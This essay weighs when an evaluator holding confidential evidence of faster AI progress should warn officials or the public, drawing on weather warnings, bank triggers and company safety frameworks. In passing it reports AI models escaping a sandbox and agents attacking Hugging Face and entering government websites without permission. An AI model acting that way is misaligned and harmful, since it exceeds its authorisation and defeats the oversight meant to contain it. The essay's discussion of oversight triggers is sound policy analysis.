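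The reassuring research has an important exception when people benefit from acting first. They can then act sensibly as individuals and still cause a disaster together, as depositors do in a bank run. The same can happen when shoppers expect a shortage, or when a crowd has only one exit. A holder should therefore ask what people could gain by acting on a warning before everyone else.

Most people would gain very little by being the first to hear that AI research had sped up. They might change their savings or career plans, or press politicians to act, but none of this depends on acting before others do. A warning about a specific ability could be more dangerous. In late November 2026, rumours spread in the AI industry that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption, which protects bank accounts and private messages. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*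 (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had not confirmed the rumours and that some experts thought them overblown. If a holder with solid evidence of such an ability warned the public, people who moved their money first might well be better off, and banks and software companies would need time to prepare.

Developers and governments fit the exception better than the public does, since many of them believe that getting to powerful AI first will bring enormous rewards. A holder therefore has more reason to worry about a race than about a panic.

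Public reactions to METR's report of 5 November fit this view. Two weeks later, Anthropic's shares started trading on the Nasdaq in what *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) called a record-breaking debut. The shares later fell below their initial price of $83 and then recovered, which could have happened for many reasons. On the day of the debut, according to Nolan, more than 100 people protested outside the company's San Francisco headquarters, calling for a ban on self-improving AI, but this protest was ordinary politics. The absence of panic is weak evidence, however, because METR's finding was technical and most people may never have heard of it.

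### What the companies did in autumn 2026

OpenAI began to slow down before that autumn's best-known warning. On 18 August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety. An unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it.

On 11 September Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). His reasons were that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation, and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and other targets without being asked to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of such agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He asked companies to take enough time to make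 their models safe, but not to halt training. He wanted outside evaluators inside every frontier company, then limits agreed between companies in democratic countries, then coordination with authoritarian governments.

*Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed the same day and said his company would match Anthropic. Elon Musk, whose company xAI was another rival, agreed too. But we can't tell how much Amodei influenced them. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Altman had already discussed a joint voluntary pause with his staff. Stanciuc also notes that 1,134 employees of AI labs had signed a letter in July asking the US government to develop ways to pace AI.

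*OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports two further steps by OpenAI. In the week before 28 September, the company paused training of its most advanced models. It had just disclosed that some of its agents had exceeded their instructions, including by entering government websites without permission. On 28 September it delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had become more persistent at finishing tasks. OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", because the company had to weigh that persistence against unauthorised behaviour.

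Amodei announced Anthropic's own delays on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, distinguishes three measures that are easy to confuse:

- **Training.** Anthropic moved pretraining of its next generation of models from November to January at the earliest, to improve their alignment and protect them from theft.
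- **Release.** It paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.
- **Use in research.** For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at improving later ones.

Amodei said that no safety or security incident had caused the training delay.

The 14-day wait is an early version of the speed limit that Amodei wants Congress to impose, but it is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days he thinks the law might require. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day wait grossly inadequate. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Claude would be enough to reach a critical level of capability. Six 14-day waits would then add 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add about 12 to 18 months.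 The real delay could be smaller, because researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited.

The Straits Times saw the shorter wait as a sign of competitive pressure. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would lose half of it. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a company with such a narrow lead can't be very cautious without risking that lead, but Anthropic delayed anyway. Perhaps it expected its rivals to slow down as well, or thought the danger was worse than losing the lead. The delay may also have harmed Anthropic less than Amodei implied, since its shares rose about 7 per cent when the market opened that day, though investors were also reacting to the rest of the news.

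OpenAI responded to the same worries without endorsing a halt. Later the same day, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence should become relative to people in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, but they also thought it imperative to keep building smarter AI. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, notes that both companies had acknowledged that slowing down could hurt them competitively.

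Not every company was pulling back. Constantin reports that on 29 November, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini model. DeepMind was openly using the kind of research that Amodei wanted to limit, though it was not reacting to him, since he announced the delay a day later.

No company said that it had sped up because of METR's report or Amodei's essays. That is mildly reassuring, but a racing company would have little reason to announce it, and only a month had passed since the report. The slowdowns aren't clear evidence that warnings about acceleration work, either. OpenAI's stated reasons were mostly about models that had misbehaved, and Cotra wrote on 25 September that both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported slowing their reinforcement learning after such incidents. Acceleration played a clearer part at Anthropic. White (2026) told Parliament that Amodei had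 called for a slower pace because the industry's progress was accelerating. But he did so eight weeks before METR published its findings, so the published report can't have prompted his call.

### How governments responded

President Trump responded to Amodei's September call by stressing competition with China. On 13 September, Stanciuc reports, he told reporters that America was ahead of China, that he wanted to keep it that way, and that "whoever wins with AI wins". He accepted that guardrails were possible but blamed "negative forces" for warning of things that he said would not happen. Mitchell's *Trump Slams Anthropic CEO Who Sounded Alarm About AI Threats* (2026) reports that he criticised Amodei by name the next day. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) reports that he also called efforts to limit AI part of a "SICK conspiracy".

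Trump had used the same argument months earlier to delay an order on AI reporting, so his interest in the race predated Amodei's warning, and the warning did not overcome it. His government also took some cooperative steps, though they don't prove that the warning changed his mind. He signed the White House Accord with leading companies on 29 September, and Amodei's second essay praises the White House for setting up a hotline with China that month for reporting AI incidents.

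The British government's reaction was cautious. In *USA* (Reed and Elmore, 2026), a written exchange in Parliament, the MP David Reed asked whether ministers had discussed Anthropic's pause with their American counterparts. Chris Elmore replied for the Foreign Office on 3 December that the UK was watching frontier AI closely and would put AI safety at the top of the agenda during its G20 presidency. He did not say whether the two governments had discussed the pause.

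All these governments were responding to public statements about companies in the United States or an allied country. It is much less certain how one of them would respond to confidential evidence that a developer in a hostile country had doubled its pace. Officials would then have the strongest reason to race and the fewest outsiders to question the evidence.

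## How sure the holder must be: false alarms and missed warnings

A mistaken warning about acceleration could start a needless race, and silence about real acceleration could leave governments unprepared. How sure a holder must be before giving a warning depends on which mistake would do more harm, and by how much. Weather forecasters face the same choice many times a year and have a simple rule for it.

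### The cost-loss rule

Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *C* the loss from giving a warning, and *B* the loss the warning would prevent if the danger is real. The holder incurs *C* whether or not the danger is real, and on average prevents a loss of *pB*. The warning is therefore worth giving when *pB* is greater than *C*, or when *p* is greater than *C*/*B*. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on AI weather forecasting, traces the rule to work by Thompson in 1952 and Murphy in 1977.

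Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply it to Aesop's fable. If six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10 when the boy calls them out, a warning costs $60. If a wolf would otherwise take three sheep worth $200 each, the warning saves $600. So the boy should cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10 per cent. At exactly 10 per cent, nine calls in ten would be false alarms and the villagers would still break even.

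*B* is usually smaller than the whole harm, because a warning rarely prevents all of it. If nobody could do anything about faster AI progress, *B* would be zero, and under this rule even certainty would not justify a warning.

Public warnings usually have greater downsides than private ones, even when they are right. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that Americans spent 234 million hours a year under tornado warnings between 1996 and 2004, time worth $2.7 billion a year. A public warning about acceleration might lead rivals to speed up. A private one mainly takes up officials' time and might leak, but it may also prevent less harm because officials may ignore it. The table compares the two in invented units.

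| | Private warning to officials | Public warning |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of giving it (*C*) | 2 | 15 |
| Loss it would prevent if the danger is real (*B*) | 20 | 50 |
| Better than silence if the probability is above | 10% | 30% |
| Credibility lost if the danger doesn't arrive (*K*) | 1 | 10 |
| Better than silence, counting credibility, if the probability is above | 14% | 42% |

The third row gives *C*/*B*, but a holder who can warn either privately or publicly should also compare the two. Going public does 13 more units of harm than a private warning and, if the warning is correct, prevents 30 more, so it is the better choice only if the holder is more than 13/30, or 43 per cent, sure. At 35 per cent, a public warning would be better than silence, but a private one would be better still.

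The last two rows include lost credibility. Suppose a false alarm makes people 10 percentage points less likely to act on the holder's later warnings, which would otherwise prevent 100 units of loss. The false alarm then adds 10 units of loss (*K*). This loss occurs only if the danger doesn't arrive, so the threshold becomes (*C* + *K*)/(*B* + *K*), which is 25/60 for the public warning. The probability above which a public warning is better than a private briefing rises to 56 per cent.

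People may also trust the holder less if it stays silent, the danger arrives and they learn that it knew. Adding 10 units to the harm of a missed warning to account for this would lower the threshold for warning the public from 42 to 36 per cent.

The holder also has to specify the danger, because the probability that justifies a warning depends on how severe the danger is. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) sets a separate threshold for each level of severity. In its example of a river flood, forecasters should warn of a moderate flood at a probability of 50 per cent, a severe one at 25 per cent and an extreme one at 20 per cent, because failing to warn of a worse flood does more harm. A holder could likewise warn of a fivefold speed-up at a lower probability than a 1.5-fold one.

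A warning of acceleration also needs a deadline after which others can call it wrong. Without one, whoever gave the warning could always claim it was only early. The model of private intelligence alerts in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018) treats every mistaken alert this way, as premature rather than false.

### Whether false alarms make people stop listening

American tornado warnings are a good test of how much false alarms reduce the credibility of warnings, because about three in four are false. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornadoes in different parts of the country between 1986 and 2004. Where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher, a tornado killed 12 to 29 per cent more people and injured 14 to 32 per cent more, other things being equal. But casualty records don't show whether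 the victims had ignored a warning.

In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues surveyed 804 residents of counties that had received tornado warnings, asking them within a month of each event what they had done. For each extra percentage point in the share of a county's warnings that were false alarms, the odds that a resident took any protective action were about 2 per cent lower. If 70 per cent of people acted in one county, about 66 per cent would act in a county where that share was ten points higher. The effect on taking shelter was larger.

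However, the people in this survey had hardly noticed the false alarms. Almost two-thirds rated their frequency at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although more than half the warnings in most areas were false. It is hard to see how false alarms could discourage people who hadn't noticed them, so some other difference between the counties may explain part of the result. Trainor and colleagues also urge caution about it.

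Lim, Liu and Egnoto, in *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), found no such effect in four online surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States. A county's actual share of false alarms did not predict whether people said they had acted on a tornado warning, and those who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to say they had. People said false alarms mostly left them relieved and grateful, and no angrier than the warning had. But about 30 per cent of respondents lived in counties where every tornado warning in the previous five years had been false, and the average share of false alarms was about 87 per cent. With so few counties where warnings were mostly accurate for comparison, the surveys could have missed a real effect.

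In an experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, participants used forecasts to decide whether to salt roads before a possible freeze. Insurance Journal's report on the results, *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015), stressed the harm from false alarms, while Lim and colleagues cite the finding that fewer false alarms did not significantly improve compliance. Both can be right if only large differences in the number of false alarms affect compliance.

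The effect of false alarms on tornado warnings is therefore probably real but modest, and it comes from dozens of warnings, whereas an AI evaluator might give one or two a year. Mackie (2023), in a briefing for University College London's Warning Research Centre, says people usually respond just as well to the next warning after a single false alarm if they understand why it happened. But an evaluator's audience includes officials and journalists, who are more likely than tornado survivors to remember who gave the false alarm.

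How far a forecaster should raise the threshold depends on how strongly people react. Roulston and Smith assume that the share of people who respond equals the threshold, so a forecaster who warns only above 60 per cent gets a 60 per cent response. If forecasts are equally likely to take any value and responding costs almost nothing, a threshold of *t* prevents losses in proportion to *t*(1 − *t*²). This is largest when *t* is about 58 per cent, whereas the plain cost-loss rule would put the threshold near zero. At the time, the UK's Met Office used a similar threshold, 60 per cent, for early warnings of severe weather.

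*Socio-meteorology* (2021) reaches a similar result by simulating floods. A run of false alarms lowers trust, so the next flood does more damage even though forecasters predict it correctly. But Roulston and Smith found that when confident forecasts are rare and people are very intolerant of false alarms, a higher threshold for warning saves less than 5 per cent, because few people respond whatever the forecaster does. A holder with a sceptical audience may therefore gain little by waiting for more certainty.

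### Swine flu in 1976 and L'Aquila in 2009

In early 1976 a new flu virus infected soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and killed one. It resembled the virus that scientists then blamed for the 1918 pandemic, and in March President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country. More than 40 million people got the vaccine, starting in October, but the virus never spread beyond the base. Officials stopped the campaign in December because the vaccine seemed to cause Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, in about one person in 100,000.

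The warning may have been reasonable even though no pandemic came, since a danger with a 10 per cent chance does not occur nine times in ten. The mistake was to require the same level of certainty for making the vaccine as for giving it to people. Making and storing it cost little compared with a pandemic, so a small chance of one justified it. Injecting millions of healthy people had greater downsides and needed better evidence, such as an outbreak somewhere else. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the campaign for the government in 1978, criticised officials for treating the two as one decision and for not settling in advance what would make them reconsider. A holder can keep such decisions separate by briefing officials on weak evidence and going public only if it gets stronger.

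Italian officials made the opposite mistake in 2009. Small tremors had shaken L'Aquila for months, and a laboratory technician was alarming people with predictions of a large earthquake, at least one of which had failed. On 31 March the government sent a panel of experts to the city, largely to calm the public. Bernardo De Bernardinis, the deputy head of civil protection, said in a television interview that there was no danger because the tremors were releasing energy. Six days later an earthquake killed 309 people. Relatives testified that the reassurance had led some victims to stay indoors that night, although local families had traditionally slept outside after strong tremors.

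In 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter. An appeal court acquitted the scientists in 2014 and shortened his sentence.

Nobody could have predicted the earthquake, and its chance of happening that week was probably below 1 per cent. But a night in the car is a minor hardship compared with a family's death, so even a small chance could have justified one. In trying to stop a false alarm, De Bernardinis presented a low risk as no risk and took that choice away from people. Some critics blame a similar fear of overreacting for the World Health Organization's late declarations of emergencies. A holder would repeat De Bernardinis's error by announcing that it had found no dangerous acceleration when its data were too weak to rule it out.

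### How evidence of acceleration misleads

The cost-loss rule needs a probability, and the most readily available signs of acceleration are poor guides to one. One such sign is people's sense of their own speed, which METR found to be badly wrong in a randomised trial of AI tools from early 2025, now long out of date. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, gave 16 experienced programmers 246 tasks on software they knew well, and chose at random which tasks they could use AI for. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 per cent, but they took 19 per cent longer with it.

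By early 2026 AI was probably speeding programmers up, but METR could no longer measure by how much. METR (2026) repeated the trial with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Those who had taken part before were 18 per cent faster with AI and new recruits were 4 per cent faster, but both results were consistent with a small slowdown. The true effect was probably larger. Many programmers refused to work without AI, and 30 to 50 per cent held back some tasks for that reason. One said he avoided submitting tasks that would take him 20 hours but that AI could finish in two. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that newer models sped programmers up materially and that the trial method was now unreliable.

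People's own estimates remained high. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers that spring, the typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. The gap arises partly because people use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value. Seven people reported gains of ten times or more on at least two questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated.

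Records of output don't rely on memory, but they have other problems. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors added eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) tried to estimate the effect on research speed. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, a standard economic formula gives a speed-up of the square root of 8, or about 2.8 times.

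The overall speed-up is 2.8 to 2.9 times whether coding is hard or easy to substitute for other work. If it is hard to substitute, AI must have made coding about 23 times faster, and researchers now spend most of their time on other things. If it is easy to substitute, coding is only about five times faster, but researchers do much more of it.

The result depends much more on whether the new code is worth as much as the old. In METR's first trial, programmers who could use AI wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for their tasks as they did without it. Kwa also lists code of little use, such as an elaborate chart that nobody would have built by hand. A writer for Redwood Research, an AI safety group, made the same point in 2025 and guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90 per cent of their code. One of Kwa's METR colleagues thought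 that wordy code and low-value code together could invalidate Kwa's argument.

The overall speed-up also depends on compute. Kwa cites a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt for calculating it, which raises the researchers' speed-up to the power 0.55. The table applies both formulas to three assumptions about the code.

| Assumption about the new code | Increase in useful code | Researchers' speed-up | Overall speed-up |
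|---|---|---|---|
| As good as the old code | 8 times | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 1.83 times as wordy | 4.4 times | 2.1 times | 1.5 times |
| 1.5 times as wordy, and half of it worthless | 2.7 times | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |

A holder who warned of an eightfold speed-up would therefore exaggerate badly, but dismissing the number altogether could mean missing a substantial change. Kwa's central estimate for researchers was 2.5 times, and the true figure could be higher because his basic calculation counts only AI's help with code. If AI also made researchers' other work only 1.3 times faster, the result of that calculation would rise from 2.8 to 3.2.

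These signs also share some errors. Staff who write more low-value code feel faster and produce more lines, so a survey and a code count that agree are weaker evidence than two independent measurements that agree.

Suppose a holder initially puts the chance that a company has doubled its pace at 20 per cent. Staff then report working three times as fast. If such a report is 90 per cent likely after a real doubling and 60 per cent likely without one, the chance of a doubling rises only to 27 per cent. With the invented figures above, that is enough for a private briefing but not for a public warning. If the holder then sees unreleased models' scores that are four times as likely after a doubling as without one, the chance rises to 60 per cent, which is just enough to go public.

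### Wording a warning so that it can be partly wrong

A holder can reduce the harm from a false alarm by stating how likely the danger is. Roulston and Smith point out that a forecaster who just says "warning" has already decided for everyone how harmful a mistake would be. A probability lets a hospital, a bank and a ministry each apply their own threshold for acting. Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Credible Forecast Guidance in a Cost-Loss Game*, cite earlier studies in which people made better decisions with numerical risks than with a single best guess, though their decisions were still not optimal.

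Some people will ignore the stated probability. In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, the villagers find no wolf and call the boy an alarmist, even though he had said a wolf was unlikely. Journalists may also report only the midpoint of a range. The holder should therefore state the uncertainty in the same sentence as the finding, where it is harder to cut.

METR did much of this in November, when it gave a range around its estimate for Anthropic and admitted that much of the redacted evidence was ambiguous. If Anthropic's true speed-up turns out to have been 1.5 times, METR's estimate will have been too high, but few people could fairly call it a false alarm. A range can also be too wide, since an official could do nothing with a warning that progress has sped up by somewhere between 1 and 10 times, even though that warning could hardly be wrong.

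Kwa's note is a good model for saying what would change the author's mind. It lists the ways the true speed-up could be below two, and says that Anthropic's internal data could settle some of them. A holder could be more specific. It might put the chance of a company staying at double its old pace for the next six months at 60 per cent, and say it would lower this if the next two models gained no more than earlier ones did, or if the extra code did not lead to more finished experiments. If the forecast then failed, readers would already know why, which is the condition under which Mackie expects them to listen next time.

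## Fixed triggers or case-by-case judgment

A holder that states in advance what would change its forecast could also state what would make it issue a warning. An escalation trigger is a condition, fixed beforehand, that obliges the holder to inform a named audience. For example, a contract might oblige an evaluator to brief a regulator within ten days of finding that a developer has doubled its pace. Without a trigger, the holder has to decide each time whether the evidence is serious enough to report.

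### Why a holder might bind itself

An evaluator that depends on a developer for access can nearly always find a reason to wait another month for more data. Suppose that giving a warning would lose the evaluator 10 units of goodwill, and that each month of delay does 1 unit of harm. The evaluator should warn at once. But suppose it feels an immediate loss 20 per cent more strongly than a later one. Warning today then feels like losing 12 units and warning next month like losing 11, so it waits. A month later it faces the same choice and waits again. After a year the delay has done 12 units of harm, and the evaluator still has to give the warning. The economist George Akerlof described this kind of procrastination in 1991. A contract that set a deadline for the warning would prevent it.

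A published rule also makes silence more informative. Suppose officials think there is a 30 per cent chance that a developer has doubled its pace. They know that the holder must report any doubling it detects, that it would detect nine in ten, and that it would mistakenly report one in 10 per cent of cases where none had occurred. If they hear nothing, they can lower their estimate to about 5 per cent. If the holder could choose whether to speak, and would report only four doublings in ten with the same rate of false reports, silence would lower the estimate only to about 22 per cent.

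Officials can take silence to mean that no trigger has fired only if they know the holder still has access, because an evaluator that a developer has shut out is silent too. The holder could state publicly every quarter that it still has access and that no trigger has fired. Some internet companies used a similar method to reveal secret government orders. They regularly stated that they had received none, so when the statement disappeared, readers could infer that an order had arrived.

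Binding itself may even help the holder keep its access, because a holder that must report every doubling isn't singling anyone out.

### How a trigger can go wrong

A developer that knows where the trigger is can try to stay below it. If the contract counts only the models available to staff on the last day of a quarter, the developer could release its best model internally a day later.

People can also misread an indicator. Anthropic once counted a missing survey answer as a "no". A trigger based on that survey would have repeated the mistake, while a person looking at the same data might have noticed it.

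Progress can also make an indicator useless, as it did with Anthropic's task-based tests. In November 2026 OpenAI suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. This would postpone the problem, but a given gain in prediction may not always bring the same gain in research ability. Whole sets of thresholds can go out of date too. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was rewriting a safety framework that mostly dated from 2023, because its models were approaching or reaching the framework's most serious thresholds.

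### Prompt corrective action

American banking law is the best test of fixed triggers. In the 1980s, supervisors let many insolvent savings institutions stay open in the hope that they would recover, and the losses grew. Congress responded in 1991 with prompt corrective action, rules that require supervisors to act when a bank's capital falls below certain levels. Capital is roughly what a bank's owners would have left after the bank repaid everyone else, so it measures how large a loss the bank can absorb.

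The table gives the main measure, total capital as a share of assets, with riskier assets counting for more. Banks must also pass other capital tests.

| Category | Capital | What the rules force |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | Nothing |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% to 10% | The bank needs the FDIC's permission to take deposits through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | The bank must submit a plan to restore its capital, usually within 45 days, limit its growth and stop paying dividends |
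| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | The supervisor must also take stronger steps, such as making the bank sell shares, merge or replace its managers |
| Critically undercapitalised | Equity of 2% or less of total assets, without risk weights | The supervisor must close the bank within 90 days, unless it and the FDIC agree that another course would work better |

After the financial crisis, Congress told its audit agency, the GAO, to study how supervisors had used these rules. According to *Government Accountability Office Reports On Prompt Corrective Action Framework*, a summary from the Australian university UNSW, the rules are meant to deal with capital shortages promptly enough to minimise losses to the deposit insurance fund.

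The rules did not achieve this in the crisis. The GAO reported in 2011 that supervisors had used them about ten times as often since 2008 as before. Every bank that supervisors put under the rules for being short of capital, and that then failed, cost the insurance fund money. These losses were about as large, as a share of the banks' assets, as those at failed banks that had never been put under the rules. This comparison leaves out banks that raised capital and survived, so it doesn't show that the rules were useless. Supervisors told the GAO that the rules had encouraged banks to raise capital and had made closures more orderly.

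The GAO's main explanation was that capital is a late signal. A bank's capital falls when it records a loss, usually well after its loans, earnings or management have started to deteriorate. By the time the bank reaches a trigger, it may be beyond saving. The GAO tested other indicators and found that measures of loan quality and liquidity helped predict which banks would fail, including some the capital triggers had missed.

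Silicon Valley Bank shows how late the signal can come. At the end of 2022 it had about $16 billion in equity and about $15 billion in unrealised losses on bonds it planned to hold to maturity. Accounting rules let it leave those losses out of its capital, so it still counted as well capitalised when the run began.

IndyMac's supervisor helped the bank avoid a trigger by letting it count $18 million early, which kept its capital above 10 per cent. Below that level, the bank would have needed the FDIC's permission to keep taking deposits through brokers.

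Supervisors' judgement did not make up for the late triggers. They had noticed early signs of trouble at many of the banks and were free to act before capital fell, but the GAO found that they did not do so consistently. One option it gave Congress was to add another trigger. That seems better than abandoning triggers, because supervisors who hesitated when they had a choice would probably have hesitated longer without a rule. A trigger can set the latest point for action while leaving people free to act sooner.

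### The thresholds that AI companies set for themselves

Many AI companies already have something like fixed triggers. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found capability thresholds in nine of twelve published policies, and listed automated AI research among the most common dangers those policies cover. The table compares OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) with Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). OpenAI has said it will revise its framework, so its thresholds may change.

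| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | AI helps as much as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | AI has helped to make AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate |
| Upper threshold | A superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost |
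| What follows | Stronger security at the lower threshold; at the upper one, a halt to development until the company has specified adequate safeguards | Adequate security, plus a written safety case before release or high-risk internal use |
| Who decides | An internal group advises, the company's leaders decide and a board committee oversees them | An internal "governance function" |
| Who outside must hear | The public gets results for major releases, which OpenAI may redact | Nobody, but the company "aims" to tell governments if it finds an unmitigated and material risk to public safety |

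A company that had doubled its pace of progress might have crossed Google DeepMind's lower threshold, as well as the factor of two that Anthropic and outsiders disagree about. But it would be far short of the fivefold speed-up in OpenAI's upper threshold. OpenAI's measure, like bank capital, also shows a change late. If progress ran at five times the old rate for three months before OpenAI accepted that the speed-up was sustained, the company would already have made as much progress as it used to make in fifteen months.

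OpenAI acknowledges this in its framework by calling the fivefold speed-up a lagging indicator and the superhuman research agent a leading one. But *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique of the framework, objects that OpenAI hasn't defined what would count as a superhuman research scientist.

The lower threshold also leaves much to judgement. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reports that by mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 "agent-workdays" of effort for every day of human work. That average seems to exceed one assistant each, but it is weak evidence about "every" researcher because spending was uneven. The median researcher spent a little over $600 a day on running agents, while those at the 90th percentile spent more than $7,000. A day of an agent's effort may also be worth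 less than a day of a good engineer's.

Google DeepMind puts no number on "substantially". It sets alert thresholds slightly earlier than the real ones to give itself time to prepare, and it may use records of its own research progress as well as tests of its models. Both are sensible ways to deal with late signals. However, it can move an alert threshold if it decides that a model is still far from the real threshold and the risk is acceptable. That may be the right response to a false alarm, but a company could also do it to ignore a real one. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, welcomed much of the latest version but found that it still relied on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

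Neither company has promised to tell a government simply because AI has sped up its research. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a section on reporting critical safety incidents externally, but faster research isn't an incident in the ordinary sense. According to the critique of OpenAI's red line, self-improvement was the only tracked danger for which the company named no outside evaluator when it released GPT-5.5.

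OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold shows that people can read the same written definition and disagree about whether an event meets it. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Fortune (2026) quoted Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who thought OpenAI had a lot of explaining to do if the attack did not count as "Critical". Another commentator thought the threshold might require a more serious flaw, such as one that gives an attacker deep control of an operating system.

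In August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber abilities in a different model, Astra. The public therefore heard before the company was sure, which is a good precedent for warnings about acceleration. OpenAI restricted much of its work with the model, later confirmed that Astra had reached the threshold, and released it about a month after the first announcement. But OpenAI alone decided whether Astra had reached the threshold and which safeguards were enough, and it announced changes to the framework in the meantime. An outside holder could at least have kept the definition fixed until the decision was made.

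### A ladder for a confidential holder

The table sketches a ladder that an evaluator and a developer could write into their contract before the evaluator sees any data. The numbers are invented. Each quarter, the evaluator estimates how much faster the developer's capabilities have grown than in an agreed earlier period. It uses three methods chosen in advance and takes the median result.

| Indicator level | Confirmation | Developer's deadline to reply | Who hears next |
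|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times the old pace, or 50% more finished experiments per researcher than six months earlier | Within 5 days, a second team at the evaluator repeats the calculation from the raw data | 10 days | The developer's board |
| 2 times | Within 5 days, a second team and an outside expert bound by the same secrecy repeat it | 5 days | The home regulator, in confidence, with the measured values |
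| 3 times, or no action by the regulator within 30 days of hearing | As at 2 times | 2 days | A legislative committee, in confidence, with the measured values; the public gets the conclusion |

The count of experiments is included because of what the GAO found about capital. The count may rise before capabilities do, and OpenAI already tracks a similar figure. A contract could also replace the single number with a few yes-or-no questions, much as the World Health Organization does for outbreaks. If the contract already lets the evaluator publish conclusions, as METR's did in November, the ladder should not remove that right.

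If the developer doesn't show in time that the reading is wrong, the evaluator warns the next audience. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a similar default inside OpenAI. When the company's monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. The ladder should also treat an end to the evaluator's access as a failure to reply, because otherwise a developer could prevent the next warning by cancelling the evaluator's contract.

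The evaluator could wait for a second reading to confirm the first, but it would come three months later. Suppose the estimates have a standard error of 0.3. If the true speed-up were 1.6 times, one reading would wrongly reach 2 about 9 per cent of the time, and two in a row less than 1 per cent. If the true figure were 2.2, one reading would reach that level 75 per cent of the time, but two in a row only 56 per cent. Repeating the calculation would not remove random error, but it would reveal mistakes within days.

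A second decision-maker then checks the evaluator's judgement, such as a panel of three people who see the evidence under the same secrecy but don't depend on the developer for access, money or jobs. Any two of them can force the evaluator to go to the next audience, even if the indicator is below the trigger. They can pause an escalation only if all three agree, and only once, for 14 days. They must also give written reasons that the next audience will eventually see. If each member had a 30 per cent chance of wrongly wanting to pause a justified escalation, independently of the others, a majority rule would pause it about 22 per cent of the time, but a unanimity rule only about 3 per cent.

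The ladder also needs a level that the developer hasn't reached yet. METR notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for companies to have at least one such tier of risk. Once a developer passed the top trigger of 3 times, none would be left, so the contract should require the two sides to agree on a higher one before then.

### Running the ladder on an ambiguous reading

Suppose the three methods give speed-ups of 1.4, 1.9 and 2.4, which is about as unclear as METR's published estimates for Anthropic. The middle result, 1.9, is high enough to start the process for telling the board but not the regulator.

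On day 5 the second team gets the same answer. On day 12 the developer replies that two of the benchmarks resemble its new training data, and that without them the middle result would be 1.6. The contract doesn't settle whether this objection is fair, so the evaluator has to examine the training data and judge for itself. The developer will probably look harder for reasons to exclude benchmarks that make it look fast than to exclude the others. But both figures are above 1.5, so the evaluator doesn't have to decide before the deadline, and the board hears on day 15.

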